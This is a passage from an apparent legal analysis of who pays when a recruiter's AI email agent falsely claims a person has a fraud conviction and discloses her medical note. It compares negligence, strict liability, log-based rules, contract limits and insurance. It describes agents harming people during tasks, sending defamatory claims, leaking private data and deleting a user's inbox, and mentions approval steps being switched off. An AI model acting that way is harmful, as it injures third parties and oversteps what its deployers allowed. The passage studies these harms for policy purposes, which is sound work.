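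This might not help Helen. A recruiter can probably foresee that an unsupervised agent will eventually send out something false about a competitor. As Weil describes the bill, that would protect the developer. But the recruiter might not be negligent even if it could foresee the harm, because reviewing everything might have cost too much. Helen could then recover from neither of them, which the bill is meant to prevent.

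Ramakrishnan disputes the claim, repeated by Weil in a July 2026 paper, that negligence law cannot apply to the decision to release a risky system. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for marketing a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan's argument is a good one for a model that might cause a disaster, but it does little for Helen, because a jury is unlikely to call it negligent to sell a mail agent that makes one harmful mistake in 100,000 messages.

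Ramakrishnan's more serious objection concerns harm that exceeds a company's assets. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer choice might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care.

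The same problem exists on a small scale. A recruiter with only $30,000 cannot pay more than that in damages, so skipping the review costs it at most $15,000 a year on average, even at the higher error rate. It will skip the review to save $20,000 and leave the public with an expected loss of $50,000. A negligence rule would do no better, because a careless recruiter still could not pay more than it has.

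If a director's supposed fraud conviction is a matter of public concern, the constitutional limit from *Gertz* also applies to strict liability for the accusation. That limit covers defamation claims, so it would not apply to the medical note, which is true, but the developer could raise other free-speech arguments.

### Who pays in practice

After a judgment against the recruiter or the developer, contracts and insurance can shift the cost to someone else. The recruiter probably accepted the developer's standard terms, and software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees. Under such a limit, if the recruiter pays $3,000 a year for the agent and owes Helen $100,000, it could recover only about $3,000 from the developer. The limit does not bind Helen, who never agreed to it.

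Suppliers also offer indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. Those that AI companies advertise mainly concern copyright and other intellectual property claims, so they would not cover a false report of a conviction or a leaked medical note. Some terms instead require the customer to indemnify the supplier for claims arising from the customer's use. If Helen won against the developer under Yao's framework or strict liability, the developer might then recover the damages from the recruiter. American courts often require clear wording before they let a company pass on the cost of its own negligence, but a well-drafted clause could undo much of what a new liability rule was meant to achieve.

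One email could involve two kinds of insurance. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li treats an agent's leak of internal data as a matter for cyber insurance, and a legally binding offer sent to the wrong person as a matter for professional liability insurance. The disclosure of Helen's medical note resembles the leak. The false claim about a conviction would more naturally fall under the recruiter's general liability policy, which in the United States usually covers libel.

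The recruiter benefits here from not having instructed the agent to make the statement. General liability policies usually exclude statements that the insured published knowing they were false, and nobody at the recruiter knew. But the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, including one that removes cover for libel and privacy claims arising from it. A recruiter whose insurer has added that exclusion could be fully liable to Helen and have no cover. Other insurers see an opportunity to sell AI cover. Yao notes that HSB, part of Munich Re, announced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March.

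Pricing is difficult for the same reason that negligence is. If one message in 100,000 is harmful, the recruiter's policy should cost about $10,000 a year, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. If one in 20,000 is harmful, the $10,000 rises to $50,000, and the insurer may not know which rate is right. Li says this is because agents behave inconsistently and leave thin records. When an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, it was hard to reconstruct what it had done and why. Yao suggests that insurers could charge less for agents with confirmation steps and good logs.

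Logs matter under all five rules because Helen could use them to find out what the recruiter told the agent, why it opened the doctor's note and whether anyone had switched off approval. But the recruiter or the developer holds them and may delete them after a month, long before she thinks of suing. Yao would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of defective design, or make the company that controlled them prove its case.

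That goes further than the current rule in American federal courts. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them. The rule covers only records that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit, so it doesn't apply to logs that the software never made. A deployer with no logs may therefore be better off in court than one whose logs show three earlier mistakes. Ramakrishnan sees the same danger when developers investigate risks, because anything they find can become evidence against them. As one remedy, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures provide for extra damages when a developer has failed to look for harmful incidents or disclose them.

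The table gives the likely result for Helen under each rule, before any contract or insurance policy shifts the cost.

| Rule | False fraud conviction | Medical note |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The recruiter pays if a worthwhile review would have caught the error. The developer pays if Helen proves a specific failing. | The recruiter probably pays where the law recognises a duty, because closing the folder cost almost nothing. |
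| Vicarious liability that ends at a frolic | The recruiter pays. | Possibly nobody pays, if a court treats the attachment as a frolic. |
| Full responsibility of the deployer | The recruiter pays. | The recruiter pays. |
| Yao's sorting by log | The recruiter and the developer may share the cost, depending on whether the product had an approval step and who switched it off. | The developer pays if the log shows no link to the task. Otherwise they may share the cost. |
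| Strict liability | The developer or the recruiter pays, depending on the statute, unless the First Amendment requires fault. Under Rhode Island's SB 358, possibly nobody. | The developer or the recruiter pays, depending on the statute. Under SB 358, the developer pays only if the recruiter could not have foreseen the disclosure. |
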